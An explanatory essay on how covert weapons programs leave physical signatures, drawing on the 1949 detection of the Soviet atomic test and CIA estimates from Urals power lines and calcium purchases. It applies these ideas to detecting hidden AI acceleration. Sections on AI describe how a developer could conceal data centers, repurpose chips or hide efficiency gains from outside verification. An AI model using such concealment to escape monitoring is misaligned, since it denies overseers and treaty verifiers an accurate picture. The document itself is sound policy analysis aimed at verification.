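# Physical signatures of secret weapons programs and the faint traces of AI acceleration

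## What counts as a signature and what counts as AI acceleration

Secret weapons programs have physical effects that intelligence agencies and international inspectors have used for decades to find the programs and judge their size. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium ore and either a reactor or a plant for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and it will want test explosions for anything beyond a simple design. A company that wants more capable artificial intelligence needs buildings full of specialised chips, which outsiders can also see. But once it has the chips, its next advance may come from a better training method. That may need only a change of code on machines the company already runs, so outsiders would see no new building, power line or delivery truck.

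### Signatures

A signature is an observable effect from which outsiders can infer the activity that caused it. Nuclear weapons work produces many signatures. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a chapter written for the US Congress, divides the work into three stages: producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, building a device around it, and fitting the device to an aircraft or missile. Producing the material is the hardest stage and, short of a test, the most visible, so international controls have concentrated there.

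How much an observer can conclude from a signature depends on whether it is unavoidable, distinctive, proportional and early.

A signature is *unavoidable* if the activity cannot proceed without producing it. *Environmental sampling and analysis as a safeguards tool* (Perkins, Holdren and Wogman, 1994) describes the production of bomb material as having such signatures. Enriching uranium and making plutonium in a reactor both produce characteristic substances, some of which escape into the surroundings. A test explosion is far more conspicuous, but a country can do without one because a competent designer can be confident that a simple fission bomb will work untested.

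A *distinctive* signature is one that little else produces. *Analytical Challenges in Detecting Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, compares the mix of isotopes, trace impurities and grain shapes in a nuclear sample to a fingerprint, because it can point to one specific facility. Distinctiveness comes in degrees. *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (Medalia, 2009) refers to "unique or suspect signatures", which includes readings that are merely suspicious.

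Whether something counts as a signature also depends on how many innocent activities look the same. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on this point. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries that signed it from handling nuclear material outside international inspection, so an uninspected plant in one of them would probably mean an illegal weapons program. There are hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, and many use the same ingredients and equipment as a nerve-gas plant. In biology, research on an offensive agent and research on a vaccine against it require the same knowledge and laboratory techniques, and no signature clearly separates them.

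Analysts can sometimes make up for weak signatures by combining them. *Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Paternoster, 1992), a Los Alamos catalogue of indicators, lists power supplies and cooling systems too large for a building's stated purpose. But many buildings use a lot of power, and Paternoster warns that single indicators can mislead and that analysts must view them in the context of a whole program.

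A *proportional* signature is one whose size tracks output. Reactors that run on natural uranium, for example, make roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Paternoster calculates that a 30-megawatt reactor running at 80 percent of capacity for a year makes about 8.7 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as a "significant quantity". An observer who knows a reactor's heat output therefore knows roughly how fast the country could accumulate plutonium. Distinctive signatures often identify an activity without showing how much it produces.

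An *early* signature appears while there is still time to act. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the formal objective of IAEA inspections is the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. Debris from a test, such as the Soviet test of 1949, is a late signature because it reaches observers only after the country has a working bomb.

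A weapons program tends to leave the least to detect in its earliest stage, when a warning would be most useful. In Paternoster's account, a program starts with grams of material in laboratory glove boxes, moves to kilograms for a prototype, and only then to tens of kilograms a year. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) suggests that sampling the environment could catch programs early, but reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. The reasons include cost, the limits of detectors and the ease of simple countermeasures.

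### Cues, discovery and measurement

A cue is prior information about where to look or what to look for. A friend in a crowded station is much easier to find if you know they are wearing a red coat and standing under the clock. In weapons intelligence, cues often come from people and paperwork. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that tracking secret biological programs would require data from many sources, above all from agents, defectors and whistleblowers. Paternoster's list for uranium enrichment includes attempts to get around export controls and to recruit foreign consultants with enrichment experience. Either would give analysts a reason to look closely at new industrial sites in that country, though neither would show a plant's location or output.

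Cues matter most for discovery (finding out that an unknown activity exists) and less for measurement (finding out how large a known activity is). The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) similarly distinguishes detecting undeclared stocks and production from narrowing the uncertainty in what countries have declared.

An inspectorate can be good at monitoring declared sites but poor at finding undeclared ones. In 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, IAEA inspectors had made it very difficult to divert significant quantities of material from the sites they monitored. But the treaty did not authorize them to search a country to verify that it had no other sites. They could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site only if they found a reason to, so in practice they needed a cue.

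Discovery and measurement also call for different signatures. A heavy power line is nearly useless for discovery in an industrial region, where there are many, but it can be excellent for measurement once someone has established what it supplies.

### How AI models use computing power

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, plus code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training builds or changes the model by adjusting the numbers. At first, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the training code shifts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and the code reinforces whatever led to success. Inference is running the model on new inputs, which may come from customers or the company's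 own researchers, and it normally leaves the numbers unchanged.

Both jobs consist of arithmetic on AI chips. Compute is the amount of calculation those chips can perform or that a job uses, though some writers also use the word for the machines themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines AI compute as the physical computers used for AI activities, and considers it promising to monitor because only a narrow supply chain produces the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets its threshold for "large-scale" AI development at thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

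AI progress comes from more compute and better software. More compute lets a developer train larger models, train them for longer or run more copies. Algorithmic progress means improvement in AI software, including methods and training data, that gives more capability from the same compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if reaching a fixed score on a test takes half as much compute this year as last year, compute efficiency has doubled. Analysts often multiply the amount of compute by a factor for software efficiency and call the product effective compute.

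Software here includes more than the training algorithm. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also counts techniques applied after the main training run, better ways for a model to use compute while it answers, and training data written by AI systems. More efficient training lets a developer build a stronger model on the chips it has. More efficient inference lets it run more copies of a model it has already built, and if those copies do research, the effect is like hiring more researchers.

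### AI acceleration and the software intelligence explosion

AI acceleration is an increase in the speed of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. They can do some or all of that research, which consists of proposing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. If a developer speeds up because it bought more chips or hired more people, that is not AI acceleration.

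Automation does not guarantee acceleration either. If AI systems write all the code but everyone still has to wait months for a training run to finish, the pace may change little. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

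The idea of such an explosion goes back to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Forethought describes three feedback loops that could cause one. AI could improve AI software, it could design better chips, or AI and robots together could build more chips. Better chip designs require changes in factories and then months of production, and making many more chips requires new factories, which take years to build. The software loop needs only a new model, which takes about three months to train, and some improvements take much less time.

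A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical version of the software loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes capabilities that keep improving "without any need to scale up physical inputs", but adds that the loop is not guaranteed to sustain itself.

Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on two opposing effects. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. But easy ideas run out, and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Chan, Winter and colleagues derive a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where *A* is the quality of the software. The exponent's λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplication, and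 β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each improvement brings the next one sooner if λ is larger than β, and progress slows if β is larger. The equation ignores shortages of data and of compute for experiments, so it gives a condition for an explosion under favourable assumptions but does not predict one.

Acceleration can also stop well short of an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range: loops that fizzle out, loops that multiply the speed of progress by some factor, and loops that run away. When λ is above β, the equation taken literally sends *A* to infinity on a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless the time each pass around the loop takes shrinks towards zero, and that progress could outpace every exponential curve without ever reaching such a date. The milder cases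 also matter to an outside observer, because a developer that had only doubled its speed would pull steadily away from its rivals without any single month looking like an explosion.

### Three things an AI developer could hide

A developer could hide a whole data center. Finding it would be much like finding an undeclared nuclear plant, and the building, the chips and the power supply are all possible signatures. Scher and Thiergart expect that finding secret data centers directly may be difficult, so they prefer to track chips from the factories that make them.

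A developer could also leave a data center in plain view and hide one of its uses. Baker and colleagues treat this case separately from hidden sites, and note that locating a data center falls far short of determining what it does. For example, a company might tell the public that a site serves customers while most of its chips run AI researchers for the company itself. An observer would then have to measure how the site's known compute is divided among its uses.

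An efficiency gain can stay hidden without a secret building or a secret change of use. A developer might find a training method that reaches last year's result with half the compute, then run it on the same chips for the same number of weeks and get a better model. The site and its declared purpose would not change. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on accounting for compute, partly because stored algorithms take up so little physical space. They accept that as algorithms improve, a given amount of compute goes further and a limit on compute becomes easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart also name algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Both papers assume a treaty under which countries declare their data centers and accept some monitoring, so an outside observer without that access would be in a weaker position.

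A company could quietly move chips from customers to AI researchers, who could then find a better training method without outsiders knowing. Someone who noticed the move would know that the research was going on, but not whether it had worked. Developers also use new AI systems internally before releasing them, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility." Hidden efficiency gains are therefore the central problem for anyone who hopes to detect AI acceleration from outside.

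## Radioactive debris and the Soviet test of 1949

A nuclear explosion in the open air is much harder to hide than a change of code. The Soviet Union set off its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. American scientists identified the explosion within about three weeks from dust on paper filters and in rainwater. They could do this only because the United States had recently begun to monitor the air, despite the doubts of some of its leading physicists.

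### Building a detection system

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a new member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a foreign atomic test. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, an account by three Navy scientists who soon took up the problem (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford), reports that they were doing nothing. Scientists had already measured fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, but they had known when each test took place. A Soviet test would come without notice, so detecting it would require constant monitoring. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world.

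Many experts thought that atomic tests could not be detected from their debris. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, chaired a panel that expressed "grave doubts" about the available techniques. Oppenheimer expected the debris particles from a high explosion to be too few and too small to catch. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, spent most of one night on the calculation and concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger grains as it cooled.

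The Air Force could check this within weeks, because the United States was about to explode three bombs in the Sandstone test series at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The Air Force tried every detection method it could get ready in time and reported the results in *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948). Acoustic instruments picked up the blasts at 1,000 to 1,700 miles. Seismographs registered them only within about 500 miles, and their records did not reliably distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Radiation counters on the ground worked out to about 600 miles, beyond which too little debris reached the surface, and they could not show what caused a rise in radiation. Filtering the air could detect concentrations about a thousand times lower, and it left a sample that chemists could analyze.

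The filter was an 8-by-18-inch sheet of paper in a box under a B-29 aircraft. About 30,000 cubic feet of air passed through it every hour. When scientists laid the used filters against photographic film, they got small separate spots instead of the even darkening they expected. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV*, this was because the radioactivity sat in a fairly small number of particles, as Henriques had thought.

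The program received little money despite its success. Northrup and Rock, two scientists in the Air Force office that ran it, wrote in the CIA's classified journal in 1966 that the Pentagon's research board had cut the office's first request from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million. By 1949 the office had only a stopgap, filters carried by weather-reconnaissance B-29s on their regular routes. From April of that year, one flew each day from Alaska to the North Pole and back, and another flew between Alaska and Japan.

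### How fission products date an explosion

When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it leaves two smaller nuclei. The split can happen in many ways, but over trillions of splits, fresh bomb debris always starts with much the same mix of isotopes. Most of them are radioactive, each with its own half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay, so the mix changes predictably with age.

For dating, a ratio between two isotopes on a filter is much more useful than the amount of either one. Nobody knows what share of the cloud the filter caught, but the share is roughly the same for both isotopes, so it largely cancels out in the ratio.

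Suppose that an explosion makes equal numbers of atoms of isotope A, with a half-life of 3 days, and isotope B, with a half-life of 12 days. (These are close to the real values for molybdenum-99 and barium-140, and Tracerlab separated both elements from its samples.) After *t* days the ratio of A to B is

2^(−t/3) ÷ 2^(−t/12) = 2^(−t/4)

so it halves every four days. If a chemist finds one atom of A for every eight of B on 10 September, the ratio has halved three times. Twelve days have passed, and the explosion took place on 29 August. The method depends on knowing the starting ratio, but not very delicately: an error of 10 percent there moves the date by about half a day.

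A reactor also splits atoms, but over months rather than in an instant. In a reactor that has run steadily for a year or more, isotopes like A and B decay as fast as the reactor makes them, so the number of atoms of each is proportional to its half-life. The ratio of A to B is then 3 to 12. An analyst who mistook a leak from this reactor for bomb debris would calculate an age of 8 days from that ratio, but comparing B with a third isotope that has a half-life of 60 days would give an age of about 35 days. Only debris from an explosion gives the same age whichever pair the chemist picks. Invention & Technology calls these ages "radioactive birthdays".

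Volcanoes are easier to rule out. They can release radon and other natural decay products of uranium and thorium, but not a fresh mix of fission products. The natural radioactivity on filters also fades quickly. In its Sandstone measurements, the U.S. Air Force found half-lives of 30 to 50 minutes for one natural component and 10 to 15 hours for another. The total activity of fission products instead falls more and more slowly, in theory as 1/*t*^1.2. On the Sandstone filters the exponent was 1.0, so total activity could help show that debris was fresh, but it dated the debris less precisely than the isotope ratios did.

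### Alert number 112

By the end of August 1949 the system had raised 111 alerts. Northrup and Rock write that the staff treated each one as a possible Soviet test, and that each turned out to be a volcanic eruption, an earthquake or an ordinary variation in background radiation. Some B-29s seemed to encounter radioactivity repeatedly, until the staff found that the aircraft were still contaminated from Eniwetok.

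On 3 September a B-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute. The Air Force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50 only a month before, so this reading would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. A second paper from the same flight gave 153. The staff in Washington spent the Labor Day weekend plotting the decay of the first sample, which looked more and more like fresh fission products.

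The Air Force then sent aircraft to find the rest of the cloud. By 16 September they had made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. The alert also prompted the British, whose next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case, notes that without the alert they might have missed important evidence as the cloud passed north of Scotland.

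On 9 September, the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, was still cautious about the cause. His *Report of Surveillance* (1949), a memo to President Truman, lists four possibilities: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford that had drifted west and then back east, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. A volcano was a serious candidate because one had erupted in the islands of northern Japan on 2 September.

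Fission products in the samples ruled out the volcano. Hanford or a Soviet plant could also have released fission products, but those should have varied in age. Tracerlab dissolved its filters at a new laboratory in Berkeley and separated the elements one by one. Los Alamos analysed a sample independently and concluded that most of the radioactivity came from fission products probably no more than a month old. John Manley, a senior scientist there, later recalled that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts working on the data were convinced that the debris came from a bomb.

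The Navy got its own evidence from rain. Its scientists had noticed that a radiation detector on their laboratory roof gave higher readings whenever it rained, because rain washes particles out of the air. They put up clean aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, and drained them into tanks. Adding aluminium sulphate to the water produced flakes that carried the particles to the bottom. The scientists had practised on old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands, where they found fission products from Sandstone in the right proportions.

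The Air Force objected that the method needed rain to fall on the right roof at the right time. Such rain fell in September 1949. Friedman and colleagues report tens of thousands of counts per minute from the Kodiak samples, but only a few from an Air Force filter they were sent to analyze. They dated the fission to no earlier than 24 August.

The debris also contained clues to the bomb's design. Tracerlab found neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and Navy chemists extracted plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater. The Air Force concluded that the bomb, like the one dropped on Nagasaki, had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell. Later analysis of the plutonium's isotopes provided further evidence against a reactor accident.

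In the official finding, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, dated the Soviet test to between 26 and 29 August. According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab estimated midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, one hour before the actual explosion. Such a close estimate was probably partly luck, given how wide the official range was.

The Pentagon's research board, still trying to save money, ordered a halt to further spending on long-range detection on 16 September, while the laboratories were working around the clock on the samples. Its chairman had to reverse the order. A panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, reviewed the evidence and endorsed the finding. The panel included Oppenheimer.

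On 23 September, officials were discussing whether to wait a few days for more chemical analysis when they learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to reach the press. They released the President's announcement at once. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) said that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." but did not explain how the government knew.

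### Conclusive but late

A test in the atmosphere inevitably released debris. Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the United States was sampling the air, but knowing would not have helped them much unless they had moved the test underground. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, both countries moved their tests underground, and airborne filters lost most of their value.

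Debris was also about as distinctive as a signature can be. A raised count on a filter was not distinctive by itself, as the 111 false alerts show, but chemical analysis made the evidence conclusive. It showed that several isotopes had formed at the same time, in samples collected thousands of miles apart, and laboratories working separately reached the same answer.

Burr finds that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still called mid-1953 "the most probable" date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years too late. Air sampling could not have corrected that forecast before the test, because debris, like a released AI model, is evidence of something that already works. In July 1948 a Navy chemist had found no fission products in pond water from Kodiak and the Aleutians, and the Navy concluded that the Soviet Union had set off no nuclear explosions in the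 air for several years. The water would have been just as clean whether the first Soviet bomb was one year away or ten.

The debris did not show how many bombs the Soviet Union had, which was what American planners most wanted to know. Its quantity, combined with weather data, gave a decent estimate of the explosion's power, around 20 kilotons, but only for the one bomb that had been tested. Soviet officials took advantage of this by hinting that they had possessed the bomb since 1947. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that they could deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. According to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Radioactive traces could sometimes point to a production site, as a contaminated fur hat from Tomsk later did, but to estimate the size of the arsenal, analysts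 needed to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet plants were making.

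## Electric power and purchased materials as measures of Soviet production

The Soviet government kept its production figures secret even from production workers. In a memoir quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, a former shop chief at the Kyshtym plutonium complex in the Urals recalled that workers packed their product in a box for the next plant without knowing how much plutonium was in it. American analysts had little hope of learning the output directly, so they tried to measure the inputs. The two most informative were electricity, used to enrich uranium, and calcium metal, used to make reactor fuel.

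The CIA knew least about enriched uranium. Its *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in its intelligence. To estimate the number of Soviet bombs, the CIA had to list several things the Soviets might have done about enrichment and take an average.

### Why electricity tracks enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the chain-reacting isotope, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. The first large Soviet enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous metal barriers. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move about 0.4 percent faster, so they pass through slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas so little that going from 0.7 to 90 percent takes more than 1,600 passes, even with perfect barriers,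 and compressors have to drive the gas through each one.

The compressors run day and night and use most of the plant's electricity. Doubling a plant's output requires twice as many of the same machines and twice the power. Making one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium this way takes about 600,000 kilowatt-hours. A steady supply of 1,000 megawatts provides 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough to make about 40 kilograms.

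Before analysts could use this, they had to know which plant to measure. In the early 1950s they knew of two secret atomic sites in the northern Urals, Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. They thought Nizhnyaya Tura was more likely to be the enrichment plant because it had a large new power station. The enrichment plant was actually at Verkh-Neyvinsk, which former prisoners of war had heard of only as "Kefirstadt", after the favorite local drink. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article that the CIA nuclear analyst Lowenhaupt wrote for the agency's classified journal, says that analysts did not connect the two names until 1955, when German scientists who had worked for the Soviet program came home and some of them defected.

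### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

The CIA hired Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, to work out how much power the Soviet atomic sites used. The Soviet Union kept information about electricity in the Urals secret, and the only serious accounts of the whole network that Reeves could get were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

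In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recalls that in August 1958 his colleague Reeves showed him a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the dispatching office in Sverdlovsk, where engineers controlled the region's grid. On the wall behind them was a diagram of power stations, substations and the lines between them. The censor had covered the names and meters with tape, and someone had cropped the edges. Reeves had never seen a Soviet dispatching office and did not know what the symbols meant. He doubted that the picture would be useful, but Lowenhaupt argued with him for days.

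Reeves first recognised one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station, because its lines connected in the same pattern as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk, so the panel at the other end of those lines had to be South Substation. From there he could follow another line to a power station near Chelyabinsk. Its panel had eight symbols that looked like generators, and British engineers who visited the station in 1957 had counted eight generators. Another station they had visited had five generators, and its panel had five of the same symbols.

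Reeves needed another three months to understand the rest of the picture and two more to work out what it implied. He later recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. Some of the best evidence came by luck. In late 1958 the Soviets published a book to celebrate forty years of electric power in the Urals. Reeves also found a second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, which showed signs of a substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk that were not visible in the first.

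The lines into Verkh-Neyvinsk from the north were outside the frame in both copies. The Soviet press reported that a line ran from the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", and the anniversary book gave its length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Then a camera balloon that had drifted over the Soviet Union turned up in water in Iceland, and its photographs showed that the route bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, the large industrial city on the way. Lowenhaupt and Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura station existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

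In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts of electricity, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used. Reeves's estimate for the Kyshtym reactor site was 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, and the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura appeared to use no more than 100. Electricity use was a weaker measure of bomb material production at Kyshtym than at Verkh-Neyvinsk, because plutonium output depends on the heat a reactor produces, not the electricity its pumps and other equipment use.

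Reeves was able to check his work within months, which intelligence analysts can seldom do. In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, though clouds hid Kyshtym. Detailed study of the pictures showed that the estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was only about 10 percent high. The pictures also confirmed his guess that certain dots on the substation panels stood for switches. He had been unsure whether they stood for transformers, whose number would have given the power directly. Because he guessed switches, he had worked from the lines and generating stations instead.

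Reeves's estimate is impressive, but other people had already established the plant's location and purpose. A few years earlier, a heavy power supply had led analysts to the wrong site.

### Estimating by subtraction

While Reeves traced power lines, economists elsewhere in the CIA tried to estimate the same figure by subtraction. They estimated how much electricity the atomic regions generated, then subtracted their estimate of what ordinary factories, railways and towns used. The remainder should have gone to the atomic plants. The economists worked in kilowatt-hours, the energy used over a period, because most factories use more power at some times than at others. Reeves could work in megawatts, the rate of flow at a given moment. CIA managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever give a reliable answer.

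Subtraction gives an imprecise estimate when the hidden use is a small part of the total. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, not counting power brought in from the Volga. If all of this was in use and ordinary consumers took 5,500 megawatts, 1,000 would be left for atomic plants. But if each of the two larger figures could be wrong by 5 percent, the remainder could be anything from 400 to 1,600 megawatts. Reeves's range for Verkh-Neyvinsk was narrower, at 850 to 1,150 megawatts.

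An analyst also has to find all the ordinary uses of power. The 1961 report answered a request to look for new industries south of Sverdlovsk that might explain the large amount of power in the area. The photo-interpreters found none, but clouds covered much of the ground. Elsewhere they traced two power lines into a clouded area near the town of Arti. Their maps showed nothing there that would need so much electricity, and they suggested that it might have some undisclosed purpose, though they also had a report of a possible chemical plant there. By subtraction alone, analysts could not determine whether unexplained power was going to a secret plant or to an ordinary factory that nobody had yet identified.

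Reeves had mostly avoided this problem because the Nizhnyaya Tura station did not supply Nizhniy Tagil, which left him almost nothing to subtract. If it had, he would have needed to know how much power the city's factories used. In the end the two methods worked best together. Reeves and the economists then spent a year reconstructing the power supply to the Urals atomic sites from 1947 to 1957, reference by reference.

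### Calcium from Bitterfeld

Purchases of a single chemical had given American analysts much earlier evidence of Soviet plans. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that his plant had just begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. He had heard that the calcium had something to do with atomic explosives and thought it was used to slow a reaction.

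The explanation was wrong, but the American atomic intelligence staff knew what the calcium was probably for. During the war, German chemists had used calcium to remove the oxygen from uranium oxide and produce uranium metal. The first plutonium reactors used uranium metal as fuel. The staff also knew that Nikolaus Riehl, who had led this work in Germany, had gone to the Soviet Union with a team. By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, according to Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

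Calcium has other uses, so the analysts asked how much calcium those uses could account for. In wartime Germany, makers of radio tubes had taken about 5 tons of fairly pure calcium a month. The railways had taken some 20 tons of calcium alloys for bearings, and the armed forces had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States, the two companies that made the metal sold only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic purposes. The British did their own survey to make sure the calcium was not a false lead.

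The purity required was even more telling than the size of the order. Boron and a few other elements absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, so even minute amounts of them in the calcium would spoil the uranium. To remove them, Bitterfeld had to distil the calcium, which no ordinary German customer had ever required. One of the sources on Bitterfeld later sold his research papers on distilling calcium to the US Army in Berlin and gave it samples of the raw and distilled metal. Frank Spedding, the American program's expert on uranium metal, analyzed the samples and found that the distilled calcium met American atomic purity standards.

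Next the analysts wanted to know where the calcium went. A source with access to the plant's files supplied a shipping record for three rail cars that had left for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow, on 26 July 1947. Riehl had written a letter from Elektrostal, and the British had learned that the town was receiving a ten-ton car of Czech uranium ore every ten days. A British agent inside Bitterfeld then began delivering monthly shipment figures, box by box, and the latest Soviet specifications. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Russians did.

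Uranium output can be estimated from the calcium supply because it takes two atoms of calcium to free each atom of uranium, whether the starting material is the oxide or the fluoride that the Soviets later used. A uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium can free at most about three tons of uranium. Some is always lost in practice, and engineers at Union Carbide, which made calcium for the American program, used the Bitterfeld data to estimate realistic losses. They calculated that distillation would turn 30 tons of raw calcium a month into about 25, enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium.

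That much metal implied a large plutonium program. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium indicated two reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, like the American ones at Hanford. They assumed that these would use about 500 tons of uranium a year and that each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year in total. The usual rule of a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day gives about 150 kilograms a year for two reactors with this total power running 80 percent of the time.

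The analysts then discounted this conclusion because their geologists estimated that the Soviets had too little uranium ore for a project on this scale. They took this as a sign that the project was in trouble. The evidence still conflicted in 1949. By then Bitterfeld had made enough distilled calcium for some 1,400 to 1,600 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or at most 1,320. That year's official estimate gave a single 250-megawatt reactor as one possibility and a reactor of a different type as another.

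Only the ore estimate was badly wrong. In June 1947 analysts thought the Soviets could draw on about 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. In 1954 the CIA estimated that East Germany alone accounted for enough ore to make 10,000 to 15,000 tons of metal by the end of 1953. Soviet reactors together reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. Lowenhaupt thought in hindsight that the best clue to this growth had been a line in the plans for a Soviet calcium plant, which provided for "the possibility of being doubled."

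Analysts could infer less about timing from the calcium. As late as mid-1949, American estimates gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The analysts assumed that the first small Soviet research reactor had started up in the second half of 1947, but it had been running since Christmas Day 1946. In February 1947 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld a new and much more realistic list of permitted impurities, probably because they had just learned from the reactor what it could tolerate. The analysts noticed the change and guessed that it came from a smaller experiment.

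Shipments also became a poor guide once the Soviets could supply themselves. Bitterfeld distilled no calcium from July 1948 until August 1949, and the analysts concluded, probably correctly, that a plant in the Soviet Union had taken over. The pause delayed a plan to sabotage the Soviet reactors. British and American officers had prepared a neutron-absorbing form of boron for their agent to slip into the calcium. The agent refused to add as much as the plan needed because he thought he would be caught, and the Soviet test in August 1949 made the plan pointless.

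### The need for a known ratio

Analysts could estimate the production of bomb material from megawatts or tons of calcium only if they knew how much of the input each unit of output required. The ratio also had to stay stable for as long as they used it.

The chemistry set an upper limit on how much uranium a given amount of calcium could produce, and an American manufacturer could supply figures for the losses. The main danger was that the Soviets might switch to magnesium, which the American program had used because it was cheaper. Calcium orders would then have collapsed while uranium production continued. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues spent a great deal of time on this possibility, but it did not happen.

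Other purchases could be converted into production estimates only with a ratio that insiders knew. In 1952 and 1953 the CIA found that Soviet buyers in Berlin were obtaining several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. Its only plausible atomic use was as backing for the barriers in a diffusion plant. To estimate how much barrier the mesh would make, the CIA needed to know how much was wasted in cutting and manufacture. Some of the Germans who returned in 1955 knew this because they had helped to set up the barrier factory.

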